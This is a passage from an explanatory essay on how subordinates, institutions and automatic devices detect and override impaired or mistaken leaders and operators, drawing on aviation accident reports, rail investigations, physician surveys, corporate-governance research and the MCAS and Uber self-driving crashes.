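The threshold also depends on the meaning of "unable", which the amendment does not define. The narrowest reading requires a diagnosed medical condition. A wider reading lets officials infer a medical problem from conduct, such as repeated incoherence. Under the widest reading, the word means whatever the vice president and cabinet decide it means.

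Just Security prefers the middle reading, and would expect both a documented pattern of behaviour and advice from doctors who know the president's condition. This seems right, because under the narrow reading a president could block removal by refusing to be examined, and the widest reading would turn the procedure into a vote of no confidence. But the middle reading depends on people close to the president keeping a record and sharing it, which Wilson's household would not have done.

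A removal procedure can also have an effect without being used. Just Security expects officials to first threaten privately to use Section 4, to persuade a president to change course. In Smith's account of Billfish, Rush's threat to report Lucas worked in much the same way. But a private bargain leaves no public record, so outsiders can't check whether it dealt with the impairment or only hid it.

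### Doctors and company directors

People may still fail to act when the rules require less of them. A doctor who reports an impaired colleague doesn't have to take over from him or prove that he will cause irretrievable harm, because the hospital or licensing board investigates and decides.

DesRoches, Rao and colleagues surveyed 1,891 American doctors for *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (2010). About 17% had direct personal knowledge of a colleague who was impaired or incompetent to practise, and two-thirds of those doctors had reported the colleague. The most common reason for not acting was that they believed somebody else was taking care of it (58 doctors), followed by believing that nothing would come of a report (46) and fearing retribution (36).

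Fear was the third most common reason these doctors gave for not acting, which fits the evidence from cockpits that much inaction has other causes. The most common reason was the belief that someone else was dealing with the problem, and some of the doctors may have been right. This is an everyday example of the volunteer's dilemma, in which each person leaves it to others to act.

The true reporting rate may be lower than two-thirds, because the doctors were describing their own conduct and most would want to appear responsible. In an earlier survey (Campbell et al., 2007), 96% of doctors agreed that they should report such colleagues, but 45% of those who had encountered one had not always done so.

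Company directors have still more power over the person they monitor. The board's job is to hire and supervise the chief executive, and if necessary to fire him, which it can do without showing that he is ill. Yet Morck (2004), in *Behavioral Finance in Corporate Governance*, argues that directors often defer to a chief executive as Milgram's participants deferred to the experimenter. Directors feel loyal to the chief executive in front of them, while the shareholders are out of sight, like Milgram's learner in another room. He thinks the directors of Enron and WorldCom, two American companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, could have asked questions and demanded answers but did not.

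Morck compares three corporate governance reforms to the variants of Milgram's experiment in which obedience fell. Independent directors resemble the fellow teachers who refused to go on. A chairman who is not the chief executive resembles the second experimenter, and an audit committee that meets without the chief executive resembles the session in which the experimenter was out of the room.

He acknowledges that there is little evidence for these remedies. Boards with more independent directors are more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, and a chief executive who is also chairman and president is less likely to be replaced. But researchers had found no consistent link between independent boards and a company's long-term performance.

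One possible reason is that many "independent" directors weren't independent. A British government review found that chief executives had recruited almost half of them through personal contacts or friendships, and that only 4% had had a formal interview. This also weakens the comparison with Milgram, since a director who owes his seat to the chief executive has an ordinary reason to keep quiet. Long-term performance may also be the wrong test, because if outside directors mainly prevent rare disasters, their effect on average results would be hard to detect.

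Tighter control of chief executives also has a drawback. Morck cites research finding that some companies with powerful chief executives do much better than companies with constrained ones, and some do much worse. He concludes that good constraints should take effect when chief executives are making an obvious mistake but not when they are carrying out a visionary strategy, and admits that outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart.

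The Navy's requirement that a captain's unfitness be "obvious and clear" is meant to do the same. It protects a bold captain from a timid or ambitious subordinate, but it also protects one like Lucas, who on the night of the convoy could still talk sensibly, cite his authority and refuse to hand over the conn.

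## Designing a human role that can warn or halt

A subordinate who must be almost certain that the leader is unfit before intervening will usually act too late, if at all. Airlines and factories have tried to make the decision easier. Some of their methods base the decision on something the monitor can count or read off an instrument. Others change what the monitor risks by intervening, or who monitors whom.

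| Device | Trigger | What the monitor must do | Step it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-communication rule | Two remarks without a proper answer | Suspect incapacitation | Judging | The captain answers fluently |
| Two-challenge rule | A deviation that continues after two warnings | Take control, in the stricter versions | Judging, taking over | The monitor still hesitates |
| Go-around limit | Aircraft outside set values at a set height | Call for a go-around | Judging | Crews land anyway |
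| Duty to object | The first officer thinks something is wrong | Tell the captain | Speaking | The captain may ignore the advice |
| Stop-work authority or line-stop cord | A worker sees a hazard or defect | Halt the work | Taking over | Workers fear blame for a needless stop |
| Captain monitors | None; it applies to the whole flight | Watch while the first officer flies | Noticing, speaking | Nobody senior checks the captain's decisions |

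### Two remarks without a proper answer

The two-communication rule came from United Airlines. As Pope quotes it, crew members should suspect subtle incapacitation when a colleague "does not respond appropriately to two verbal communications". One unanswered remark is enough if the aircraft has also deviated significantly from a standard procedure or flight profile.

Under the rule, a first officer doesn't have to decide whether the captain has had a stroke, is sulking or is tired. He speaks, waits, speaks again and counts two unanswered calls. If he turns out to be wrong, he can say that he followed a procedure, which is easier to defend than an opinion about the captain's health. The rule seems to work well when the captain is silent, since second pilots who were trained and forewarned failed in only 1 in 400 simulated incapacitations.

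Airlines have disagreed about what should happen after the count. According to Pope, most flight managers added a sentence saying that the monitor "will assume command and control" if safety is about to be compromised. Some then softened this to require only that the monitor be prepared to take command. They worried that a healthy captain who had deviated on purpose might fight over the controls with a first officer who felt obliged to take over. The worry is reasonable, but the softer wording leaves the first officer to decide whether to take command, which the count was supposed to settle.

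Pope also describes how an answer can defeat the rule. A taciturn captain turns 20 degrees off course and climbs 700 feet without explanation. The first officer asks whether he is all right, and the captain answers with a sneer, "Of course!" The first officer stops suspecting incapacitation, and the aircraft begins another turn. The word "appropriately" could cover a reply like this, but the first officer would then have to judge the captain again to decide whether the answer was appropriate.

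First Air flight 6560, a Boeing 737, crashed in much this way on 20 August 2011 while approaching Resolute Bay in the Canadian Arctic. The captain was flying, and the aircraft drifted steadily to the right of the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline. The first officer, who had been a captain on another type of aircraft, repeatedly told the captain that they were off the beam and mentioned the high ground to the right of the runway. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002* describes the sequence of events.

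| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:40:30 | The first officer suggests going around and then talking the problem through. The captain continues |
| 16:40:41 | The first officer says they are three miles out and not configured for landing. The captain takes this as a reminder and carries on configuring the aircraft |
| 16:41:16 | The captain says something similar once happened to another pilot, and continues |
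| 16:41:46 | The first officer calls the captain by his first name and says again that he is worried |
| 16:41:48 | An automatic voice warns of the descent rate. The first officer tells the captain to go around |
| 16:41:51 | The captain calls for go-around thrust, too late to avoid the ground |

First Air had a two-communication rule, which allowed the first officer to take over from an incapacitated colleague. But this captain was answering and moving the controls. The board classed his persistence as subtle incapacitation, probably caused by stress and workload, and thought the first officer had not recognised it as such. That is a very broad use of the term, because almost any overloaded captain who sticks to a bad plan would count as incapacitated. The board's more useful criticism was that the company gave first officers no guidance on what to do when a captain responds but does not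 change an unsafe course.

### Two warnings without a correction

The two-challenge rule deals with that captain by counting uncorrected deviations instead of missing replies. *The Human Factor*, a column in *Flying* magazine, applies it to landings. If the monitoring pilot sees the aircraft outside the limits for a stable approach, they state the deviation. The pilot flying must reply "Correcting" and make a visible correction immediately. If the deviation continues or gets worse, the monitor calls it again. Stricter versions then require the monitor to take control.

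A fluent answer does not reset this count. On First Air 6560, the first officer could have reached a count of two by 16:40:41 at the latest, 67 seconds before the automatic warning.

However, a first officer can know the rule and still not act. In July 2011, the captain of a Sikorsky S-92 helicopter leaving a vessel at sea let the nose rise to 23 degrees and did not recover as the helicopter lost height. He may have been disoriented. The operator's two-challenge rule required the first officer to take control, but he did not, and the helicopter came within 38 feet of the water. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists two similar airline accidents. At Yogyakarta in 2007, the captain ignored repeated warnings to go around, and the first officer did not take over, although company instructions required him to. The aircraft ran off the runway and 21 people died. At Mangalore in 2010,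 the first officer told the captain three times to go around but did not take over, and 158 people died. Investigators partly blamed ambiguous instructions about whether a first officer could start a go-around himself.

The board chose these cases because the rule had failed in them, so they do not show how often it fails.

Partial corrections are another weakness. A captain who repeatedly descends through his assigned altitude and levels off late resets the count to zero each time. An airline could fix this by counting deviations over the whole flight.

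Some airlines also give first officers a ladder of wordings, so that they do not have to invent a stronger phrase under pressure. The PACE model has four steps:

1. Probing: ask whether the aircraft is below the glide path.
2. Alerting: state how far below it is.
3. Challenging: say that they are at risk of crashing and have to go around.
4. Emergency: announce "I have control" and go around.

First Air's first officer probed, alerted and suggested an alternative. He never said what would happen if they continued, and he never reached the fourth step, taking over, which nobody had told him he could do. That step is probably the chief value of PACE, because an airline that adopts PACE gives first officers permission in advance to take over from a conscious captain. Besco wanted co-pilots to have something like the fighter pilot's call "Lead, Break Hard Right", which a flight leader obeys without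 asking for reasons.

But going through every step takes time. If each step takes ten seconds, an aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute loses about 470 feet before the monitor has control. The model therefore allows a monitor to skip steps, and he should do so near the ground.

### Limits that oblige crews to go around

A go-around limit means the first officer doesn't have to judge the captain. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, describes the usual system of "gates". At a set height, the speed, descent rate, engine power, flight path and position of the flaps and landing gear must all be within set values. If they are not, the crew must abandon the landing. The first officer only has to check the readings against those values, and the required action is the same whether the cause is the captain's illness, the captain's stubbornness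 or the wind.

Crews rarely go around when an approach breaks these limits. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, crews continue about 388 of the 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000 flown. IATA found that unstable approaches contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020.

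Crews that have accidents do not seem unusually stubborn. *Go-around Decision Making* summarises a 1998 study of accidents and serious incidents in which 17% of crews had started a go-around when conditions called for one. The studies used different criteria, so 17% and 3% are not directly comparable, but both suggest that most crews continue the approach in such conditions.

Nearly all of those 388 approaches end in a normal landing, and each such landing gives both pilots a reason to think the limit is too strict. Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* also warns that go-arounds have their own risks, which the industry must understand before encouraging more go-arounds.

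Rank weakens the limits further. Becker and Ayton describe a 2020 simulator study by Behrend and Dehais in which 62 commercial pilots met a tailwind that required a go-around, but only about half went around. Captains and first officers made similar choices when flying, but captains started a go-around significantly more often than first officers when monitoring. A number on a display therefore does not remove the authority gradient, because someone still has to act on the number.

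Each limit needs a fixed call that can mean only one thing. The crew of First Air 6560 should have gone around when the needle showing the aircraft's position relative to the beam reached full deflection or, failing that, when the aircraft was still unstable below 1,000 feet. The company had no standard phrase for an unstable approach, so the first officer made up his own, and the captain took it for a reminder to extend the flaps.

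Airlines might also do better with looser limits. Flying's column recommends asking pilots what the limits should be, because they are more likely to follow limits they helped choose. Suppose a looser limit applies to only the worst 100 of the 400 unstable approaches, but crews obey it half the time. That would produce 50 go-arounds instead of 12, all on the approaches that most needed one. The drawback is that the other 300 would lose the protection of the stricter limit, which is weak because crews usually ignore it.

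### A duty to object and a right to stop

Another approach is to change what a monitor risks by speaking up. By 1990, American Airlines' flight procedures had for more than 25 years required first officers to tell the captain immediately if they believed the aircraft was in jeopardy or badly handled. The captain could disregard the advice, but however often he did, the first officer would be "held responsible for always offering such advice", as Besco quotes it.

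This requires first officers to object rather than just permitting them to. The captain cannot order a first officer to stop objecting, and has no grounds for complaining to the company about one who persists. Besco thought copilots would not keep offering advice without that kind of support, though he gives no figures showing that American's copilots spoke up more than others.

How well a duty to intervene works depends heavily on enforcement. In the earlier model, a first officer who loses 200 by intervening acts only if the chance that the captain is wrong exceeds 24%. If the airline also penalised silence by 200, the two penalties would cancel and the threshold would fall to 2%. But an airline seldom learns about silence on a flight that lands safely. If it discovers one case in ten, the expected penalty is only 20, and the threshold falls only to 22%. A duty that nobody checks will therefore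 do little for a first officer who dreads the captain's reaction, although it does protect one who mainly fears the company's.

The clause also provides only for advice. Stop-work authority, common in the oil, chemical and construction industries, lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. In Toyota's version, a worker who sees a defect or hazard pulls a cord to call a team leader. The assembly line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that section.

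That delay is clever because it makes pulling the cord a warning that becomes a halt only if nobody deals with the problem, so the worker never has to overrule anyone. Many false alarms only require the team leader to walk over. Managers can also count the pulls. If nobody in a section ever pulls the cord, either the work is faultless or the workers don't believe the promise that they won't be blamed, and a manager can find out which.

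Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, which limits how far airlines can copy other industries' rules for halting work. The nearest equivalent to a halt is a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. This gives them time to discuss a disagreement and leaves the captain in command.

### Accidents are more common when the captain flies

All of these devices try to make a junior monitor more effective at checking a senior pilot. Airlines could instead have the senior pilot monitor, and accident records give some reason to try it. Accidents and serious incidents happen more often when the captain flies and the first officer monitors than when the roles are reversed, a finding called the role assignment effect.

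Becker and Ayton looked for it in events from 2000 to 2020, excluding those caused by technical failure alone. They could establish who was flying in 841 cases.

| | Captain flying | First officer flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond repair | 163 | 41 | 80% |
| Serious incidents | 394 | 184 | 68% |
| Incidents | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| All events | 597 | 244 | 71% |
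| Deaths | 4,079 | 1,239 | 77% |

The captain's share ranged across all regions of the world from 66% for North American airlines to 83% for those in South America and the Caribbean.

These figures mean little unless captains and first officers fly equally often. Airlines say they do, and Becker and Ayton tested this using bird and wildlife strikes, which should reflect how the flying is divided because birds hit aircraft no matter who is flying. The captain was at the controls in 14 of the 30 strikes for which they could identify who was flying.

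Thirty bird strikes is a small sample, so the captains' true share of flying could plausibly be as high as 66%. In that case, flights with the captain at the controls would be only about a quarter more dangerous, instead of more than twice as dangerous. A more serious problem is that bird strikes don't occur mainly on hard landings, so the sample may underrepresent the flights that captains are most likely to fly. Captains must fly in some kinds of low visibility and at a few demanding airports, and some probably choose to fly when the weather is bad. Becker and Ayton consider compulsory captain-only flying rare, but the bird strikes can't be used to measure how often captains keep a difficult flight for themselves.

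Captains who take over at the last moment could also inflate the figures. The researchers counted the captain as flying if a first officer bounced a landing and the captain then took the controls and crashed, or if both pilots moved the controls together. But even if the first officer is counted as flying in all of these events, the captain was still flying in 490 of 841, or 58%.

The strongest evidence for a real effect may come from the destroyed aircraft. Becker and Ayton judged whether the pilots could have prevented each loss. Captains were flying in nine of the 19 losses judged unpreventable and first officers in ten, but captains were flying in 149 of the 179 judged preventable. If the only difference were that captains flew more, they should have been flying in most of the losses in both groups. One author made many of these judgements from reports that often showed who was flying,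 which could have biased him. A second expert checked 32 events and agreed with him on preventability every time.

The data offer weaker evidence about why the effect exists. Across all events, poor teamwork was about as common whoever was flying. It was linked to having the captain fly only in events where the aircraft was destroyed. Investigators also don't have to record who was flying, so the researchers could not use almost two-thirds of the events they had selected.

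*Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) reports on a review by Beveridge and colleagues that screened 673 studies and found 18 that bore directly on the question. Sixteen of the 18 found that performance depended on who was flying. The reviewers suggest three causes: flying leaves the captain less attention for decisions, first officers have less experience of what to look for, and rank discourages them from speaking up. They add that having the controls itself gives a pilot some status, so a first officer monitoring a captain has to overcome that as well as the captain's rank. One of the studies found that monitors were more assertive about an outside threat than about the other pilot's mistake, which fits the rank explanation better than the inexperience one.

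### Should captains always monitor?

If the effect is entirely causal, giving every flight the accident rate of those that first officers fly would reduce Becker and Ayton's 841 events to 488, a drop of 42%. If the last-minute takeovers are counted as first officers' flights, the drop would be 17%. Both figures are optimistic because first officers would also have to fly the difficult landings that captains now keep.

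Berman's cockpit observations also support the proposal, since captains caught more than twice as large a share of their colleagues' deviations as first officers did. Everyone accepts it when a captain takes over by saying "I have control". If the captain collapses, the first officer is already flying, as at Surabaya. Werfelman notes that ship captains and control-room supervisors mostly leave the controls to others for similar reasons.

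But a captain who monitors still makes the decisions. At Lubbock the first officer was already flying, and she needed a way to overrule the captain's decision. Captains who never flew would also lose their handling skills, as Becker and Ayton acknowledge, and would then be less able to take over when a first officer got into trouble.

Partial versions avoid some of this. By 1992 a major European airline had first officers fly every descent and approach down to the height at which the crew must decide whether to land. In the usual form of this procedure, the captain takes over for the landing only if he can see the runway. Otherwise the first officer goes around. Apart from any effect on workload, this guards against a distracted or unconscious captain, because if he says nothing, the first officer goes around instead of continuing toward a crash. The drawback is that control changes hands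 close to the ground on every successful approach.

Another suggestion is for captains to hand over the controls when workload rises, but they seem to do the opposite. In 52 of the 55 announced changes of control that Becker and Ayton found, the captain took over from the first officer. A captain who feels responsible for a deteriorating flight will naturally want to hold the controls, so advice alone is unlikely to change this.

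Becker and Ayton's most radical idea is to qualify both pilots as captains, alternate command between flights, and have the pilot in command monitor while the other flies. Both would still take turns flying, and neither would permanently outrank the other. But airlines would have to train every pilot to a captain's standard, and new pilots would need somewhere else to gain experience. Two captains could also take longer to settle a disagreement. A trial on a few routes would be a sensible start, since nobody has yet shown that reassigning the roles prevents accidents.

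Pilots' attitudes might matter as much as their position in the cockpit. In surveys for his doctoral thesis, Becker found that pilots who saw themselves more as risk managers than as aircraft operators were more cautious and thought more highly of the second-in-command's status. This is a correlation, and cautious people may prefer to describe themselves as risk managers.

### What crew training changes

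Crew resource management is the industry's main answer to all these problems. International rules have required it for all pilots since 1995. It covers communication, decision-making, workload and assertiveness, and since about 2005 it has also taught crews to anticipate threats and catch errors before they grow. A full programme has three phases: a course that introduces the ideas, repeated practice with feedback, and procedures that build the skills into daily flying.

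The evidence for this training is better on pilots' attitudes and their behaviour in training than on accidents. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada cites studies in which introductory courses improved attitudes to teamwork, and others in which repeated practice changed how crews performed in simulators and on flights. But pilots may approve of speaking up without doing it, and crews who know an instructor is watching risk little by being assertive.

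Becker and Ayton are pessimistic about the training because the share of events with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because that share can rise while both kinds of accident become rarer, if accidents with the first officer flying fall faster. Flying did become safer overall, with the fatal accident rate falling below one per million flights by 1990 and below 0.5 from 2000 onwards. The rise in the captain's share shows that training has not removed the difference between the roles, but it doesn't show that training has failed.

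Courses also vary so much that an average effect would be a poor guide to any one airline. The Canadian regulator had designed its introductory course to last two days. When investigators sat in on First Air's version, it lasted four and a half hours, including 80 minutes of breaks. It left out five required subjects, among them decision-making, workload and conflict resolution. The regulator's material had a single slide on the PACE model, in a part that First Air skipped. Neither instructor had been trained to lead this kind of course, and the new pilots barely joined in.

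The investigators could not establish what the pilots of flight 6560 had studied, but thought it was probably similar. Both had also attended refresher training within the previous nine months. Their accident therefore does little to show that good training fails, but it is quite good evidence that a completed course on a pilot's record is a poor guide to whether he can challenge a captain.

Training has also neglected the last step of an intervention, taking control. In 2022 the FAA advised American airlines to teach every pilot how to take control when monitoring, and how to respond when a colleague does so. According to Becker and Ayton, this was the first such guidance to cover all ranks, and European rules required practice in taking over only for captains who train others. If they are right, airlines had told first officers to intervene for four decades but had seldom let them practice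 taking control from a conscious captain.

### What a workable role needs

The trigger for intervening should depend on what the aircraft is doing, not on the captain's state of mind. The captain's silence is a good trigger for incapacitation, but the monitor also needs one that applies even if the captain keeps talking, such as full needle deflection or a deviation that continues after two calls. The airline should specify the exact words the monitor must say when this happens.

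If the first officer has the authority to take control, the captain must have a matching duty to give it up. Pope asks who lets go when two pilots both believe they should be flying. The simplest answer is that whoever hears "I have control" lets go, and they argue about it later. This rule would be dangerous if it let a mistaken first officer do whatever he liked, so an airline could limit the right near the ground to one action, climbing away. The captain could take the controls back at a safe height.

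When the autopilot is flying at critical moments, procedures require the pilot flying to keep hands and feet lightly on the controls, ready to take over. Becker and Ayton point out that, oddly, procedures don't require the monitor to do the same when a human is flying. Doing so might save a second or two and make a takeover feel less drastic, but it could also make both pilots steer at once more often, so airlines should test it in simulators first.

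Protection from reprisal should cover the captain's displeasure as well as formal discipline. An airline can promise never to ask pilots to justify a go-around, and can let first officers avoid flying with a captain they have just overruled. Simulator instructors should sometimes have the captain stay alert, answer every challenge plausibly and keep flying towards the ground, because this is harder for first officers to handle than a captain who falls silent.

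Finally, the airline has to decide how many false alarms it will accept, and the number may be large. On the figures behind the 1% rule, a given pilot becomes incapacitated during the critical minutes of about one flight in 10 million. Suppose a healthy pilot misses two remarks in a row during those minutes on one flight in 1,000. Then 10,000 healthy pilots would trigger the two-communication rule for every incapacitated one. If each trigger led straight to a takeover, the rule would save lives overall only if fewer than one needless takeover in 10,000 caused a crash.

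A simple check between the count and the takeover prevents most needless takeovers. If a shout and a hand on the shoulder rouse 99% of the healthy pilots, 100 needless takeovers remain for each necessary one. Captains need to know in advance that the airline accepts those 100, because the first officer cannot tell which takeover is necessary.

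## Machines that override people, and people who supervise machines

After two calls go unanswered, a first officer must still take the controls from a superior. Engineers can instead have a machine intervene as soon as its sensors detect preset conditions, so that no one has to risk their career by overruling a superior. Railways have relied on such devices for about a century, and some aircraft now carry them. Designers can also put a machine in control and have a person watch it for mistakes.

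### Devices that take over from the operator

| Device | What it senses | Trigger | Action | How the operator cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-man's control | Pressure on a pedal or handle | The pressure stops | Cuts power and brakes the train | Restores the pressure |
| Vigilance control | The driver's use of the controls | No action for a set time, then no response to a light and a buzzer | Brakes the train | Presses a button or uses a control |
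| Automatic train protection | The train's speed, and the signals and speed limits ahead | The train is going too fast to stop or slow in time | Brakes the train | Usually cannot until the train has slowed, but can isolate the equipment |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | The aircraft's position and path, and a stored map of the terrain | There is only just room left to pull up | Rolls the wings level and pulls up | Uses an override switch |
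| Emergency autoland | Cabin pressure, the pilot's inputs and a button | Pressure loss, pilot inactivity or a press of the button | Flies to an airport, lands and stops | Disconnects the autopilot |

Dead-man's and vigilance controls monitor the driver, while automatic train protection and ground-collision avoidance monitor the vehicle and so work whether the operator is unconscious, distracted or mistaken. At Goodwell, train protection would have braked the eastbound freight train even though neither man responded to the signals. The NTSB has counted more than 150 American accidents since 1969 that positive train control, the US version of train protection, could have prevented.

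The US Air Force began fitting automatic ground-collision avoidance to its F-16 fighters in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In one case, a student passed out during a hard turn and his aircraft dived towards the ground. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed him to recover, but the student couldn't hear. The system pulled the student's aircraft out of the dive.

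The system waits until almost the last moment so that it won't interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose. That works in a fighter, which can pull up sharply. According to *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), the Air Force has also tested the idea on transports and bombers, which cannot manoeuvre as hard. A less agile aircraft has to start its recovery earlier, when a healthy pilot may still be about to act, so the system will probably either give more false alarms or protect less.

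### The first emergency use of Autoland

Garmin's Autoland is designed for small aircraft, which often have only one pilot. The company said the system was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025 (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). The aircraft was a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers.

A King Air B200 from Aspen, Colorado, was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's Emergency Autoland system engaged automatically, selected an airport near Denver, lowered the flaps and landing gear on the way in, and landed the aircraft safely. It also broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but neither pilot was incapacitated, according to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*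 (2025).

The operator said the pilots deliberately left the system engaged. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could not use only part of the system. They watched it fly and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

It was reasonable for the system to engage, because a loss of pressure can leave pilots unconscious within about a minute, and no one intervened in time when this happened to the Helios crew. But the system also announced a conclusion about the pilots' health, which it had inferred from the cabin's pressure without measuring their health directly. The controller thought the aircraft had no working radio. A nearby pilot heard a voice, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure, but only a couple of times.

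The flight is good evidence that Autoland can fly and land an aircraft in a real emergency, but it provides no evidence about whether the system would detect a pilot who became ill at normal cabin pressure. The account of the pilots' condition comes from their employer, and people short of oxygen are poor judges of their own state, but the prompt use of masks makes the account believable.

### The Waterfall rail accident

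On 31 January 2003, a four-car passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and accelerated at full power towards a curve with a 60 km/h limit. It reached the curve about a minute and a half later at roughly 117 km/h and overturned, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated soon after leaving the station. The special commission of inquiry thought a heart condition was the most likely cause, according to Rail Express' *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety*.

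The railway had two safeguards against a driver's collapse, a dead-man's control and a guard at the back of the train. Neither stopped it.

The dead-man's control had a foot pedal that was meant to spring up if the driver collapsed. Pressing it down took about 9 kg of force, but holding it down took only 4 to 5.5 kg. The driver weighed about 118 kg. When investigators asked police volunteers of his build to feign collapse in a simulator, the weight of their legs alone was enough to hold the pedal down.

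An instructor had reported this fault in 1988, after finding that his legs could hold the pedal down. The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the effect, then accepted in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver over 115 kg. The investigation found no evidence that anyone had improved the pedal's safety in the next 12 years.

Some drivers also disabled the pedal on purpose by wedging it with the stick of a signal flag. Investigators examined 29 other randomly chosen cars and found matching wear marks in all of them, although maintenance staff may have made some of the marks. The wedge spared a driver from holding the pedal for hours, but it left the train unprotected if he collapsed.

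The guard had a working emergency brake, which the crew had tested that morning, but he didn't use it. He probably had enough time, since trains gain speed more slowly as they go faster and this one had probably been above the section's 75 km/h limit for at least half a minute. Investigators calculated that the train might have stayed upright on that curve at 110 km/h. Hard braking would have slowed it from 117 to 110 km/h in about two seconds once the brakes took hold. Even braking very late could have helped, though the train would still have had to get round a sharper curve just beyond.

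Several things made the guard less likely to act. His training had not covered how to recognise or respond to a speeding train. Drivers generally expected a guard to try the intercom or bell before braking, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers about anything. Speeding was also common. In the week up to the accident, 37% of trains covered the section faster than the speed limits allowed, and some drivers said they could not otherwise keep to the timetable. Feeling the train go fast was therefore weak evidence that the driver was ill. Many passengers said afterwards that the train was going much faster than normal, but by then they knew about the accident.

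The train's stopping positions may have been an earlier sign. It stopped 22 metres past its marker at the station before Waterfall and 15 metres past at Waterfall itself. The previous day, the same crew had stopped 3 metres past the marker at the first station and exactly on it at Waterfall. The train still stopped within the platform each time, so a guard could easily have thought nothing of it.

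The safeguards also weakened each other. The railway's medical procedures were based on the assumption that the dead-man's control would always stop the train, so a driver's poor health seemed less dangerous than it was. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that each safeguard depended on another one working. Adding a second safeguard reduces risk by less than people expect if they then relax the first.

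A vigilance control would have prevented the accident, according to a study for the special commission. Some other trains on the network already had one. The quickest types applied the brakes after just under 60 seconds without a response, and the driver's last action probably came about 68 seconds before the train passed a signal near the curve. The investigators warned that a train could overturn sooner on other track. Rutten and colleagues also cite reports that vigilance controls cause repetitive strain injuries and that some operators press the button automatically without being alert.

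### MCAS and the pilots it overrode

At Waterfall the device failed to intervene. A machine can also intervene when the people in charge are right, as one did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, set further forward, which tended to raise the nose even more when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS used a small vane on the side of the nose that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

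On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack vane on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. The captain used the switches on his control column to bring the nose back up more than 20 times, but MCAS, an automated flight-control function, pushed it down again each time. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, a similar false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

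The pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the tail's motor. But the flight manual did not mention MCAS, so the Lion Air crew had to recognise the problem from its effects while other false warnings sounded. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

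The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew used the switches and landed safely. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit had worked out what was wrong. He had no controls to handle, so he was free to think about the cause.

A single sensor was a poor basis for taking control because most of the activations it triggered could be false alarms. Suppose a vane gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, and pilots let the nose get dangerously high on one flight in a million. By Bayes' rule, 10 out of 11 activations would then be false alarms. These figures are invented, but the share of false alarms rises as pilot error becomes rarer.

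Boeing's revised version compares both vanes and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, so the revised version leaves the pilots to decide. A third sensor would allow a majority vote, but that is reliable only if the sensors fail independently. On a Lufthansa Airbus A321 in 2014, two of three vanes froze at the same angle, and the system rejected the reading from the working one. The aircraft pitched down and lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control by switching off part of the system.

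### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

When the machine is in control, the person's job is to catch its errors. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change restarted its prediction of her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision. Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking, so the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

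According to the NTSB, the operator spent about a third of the trip looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision of its operators as a contributing factor.

Uber had removed two other safeguards. The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the collision and found that its braking would have prevented 17 and reduced the speed of impact in the other three. A few months before the accident, Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A second person might have told the operator to put the phone away.

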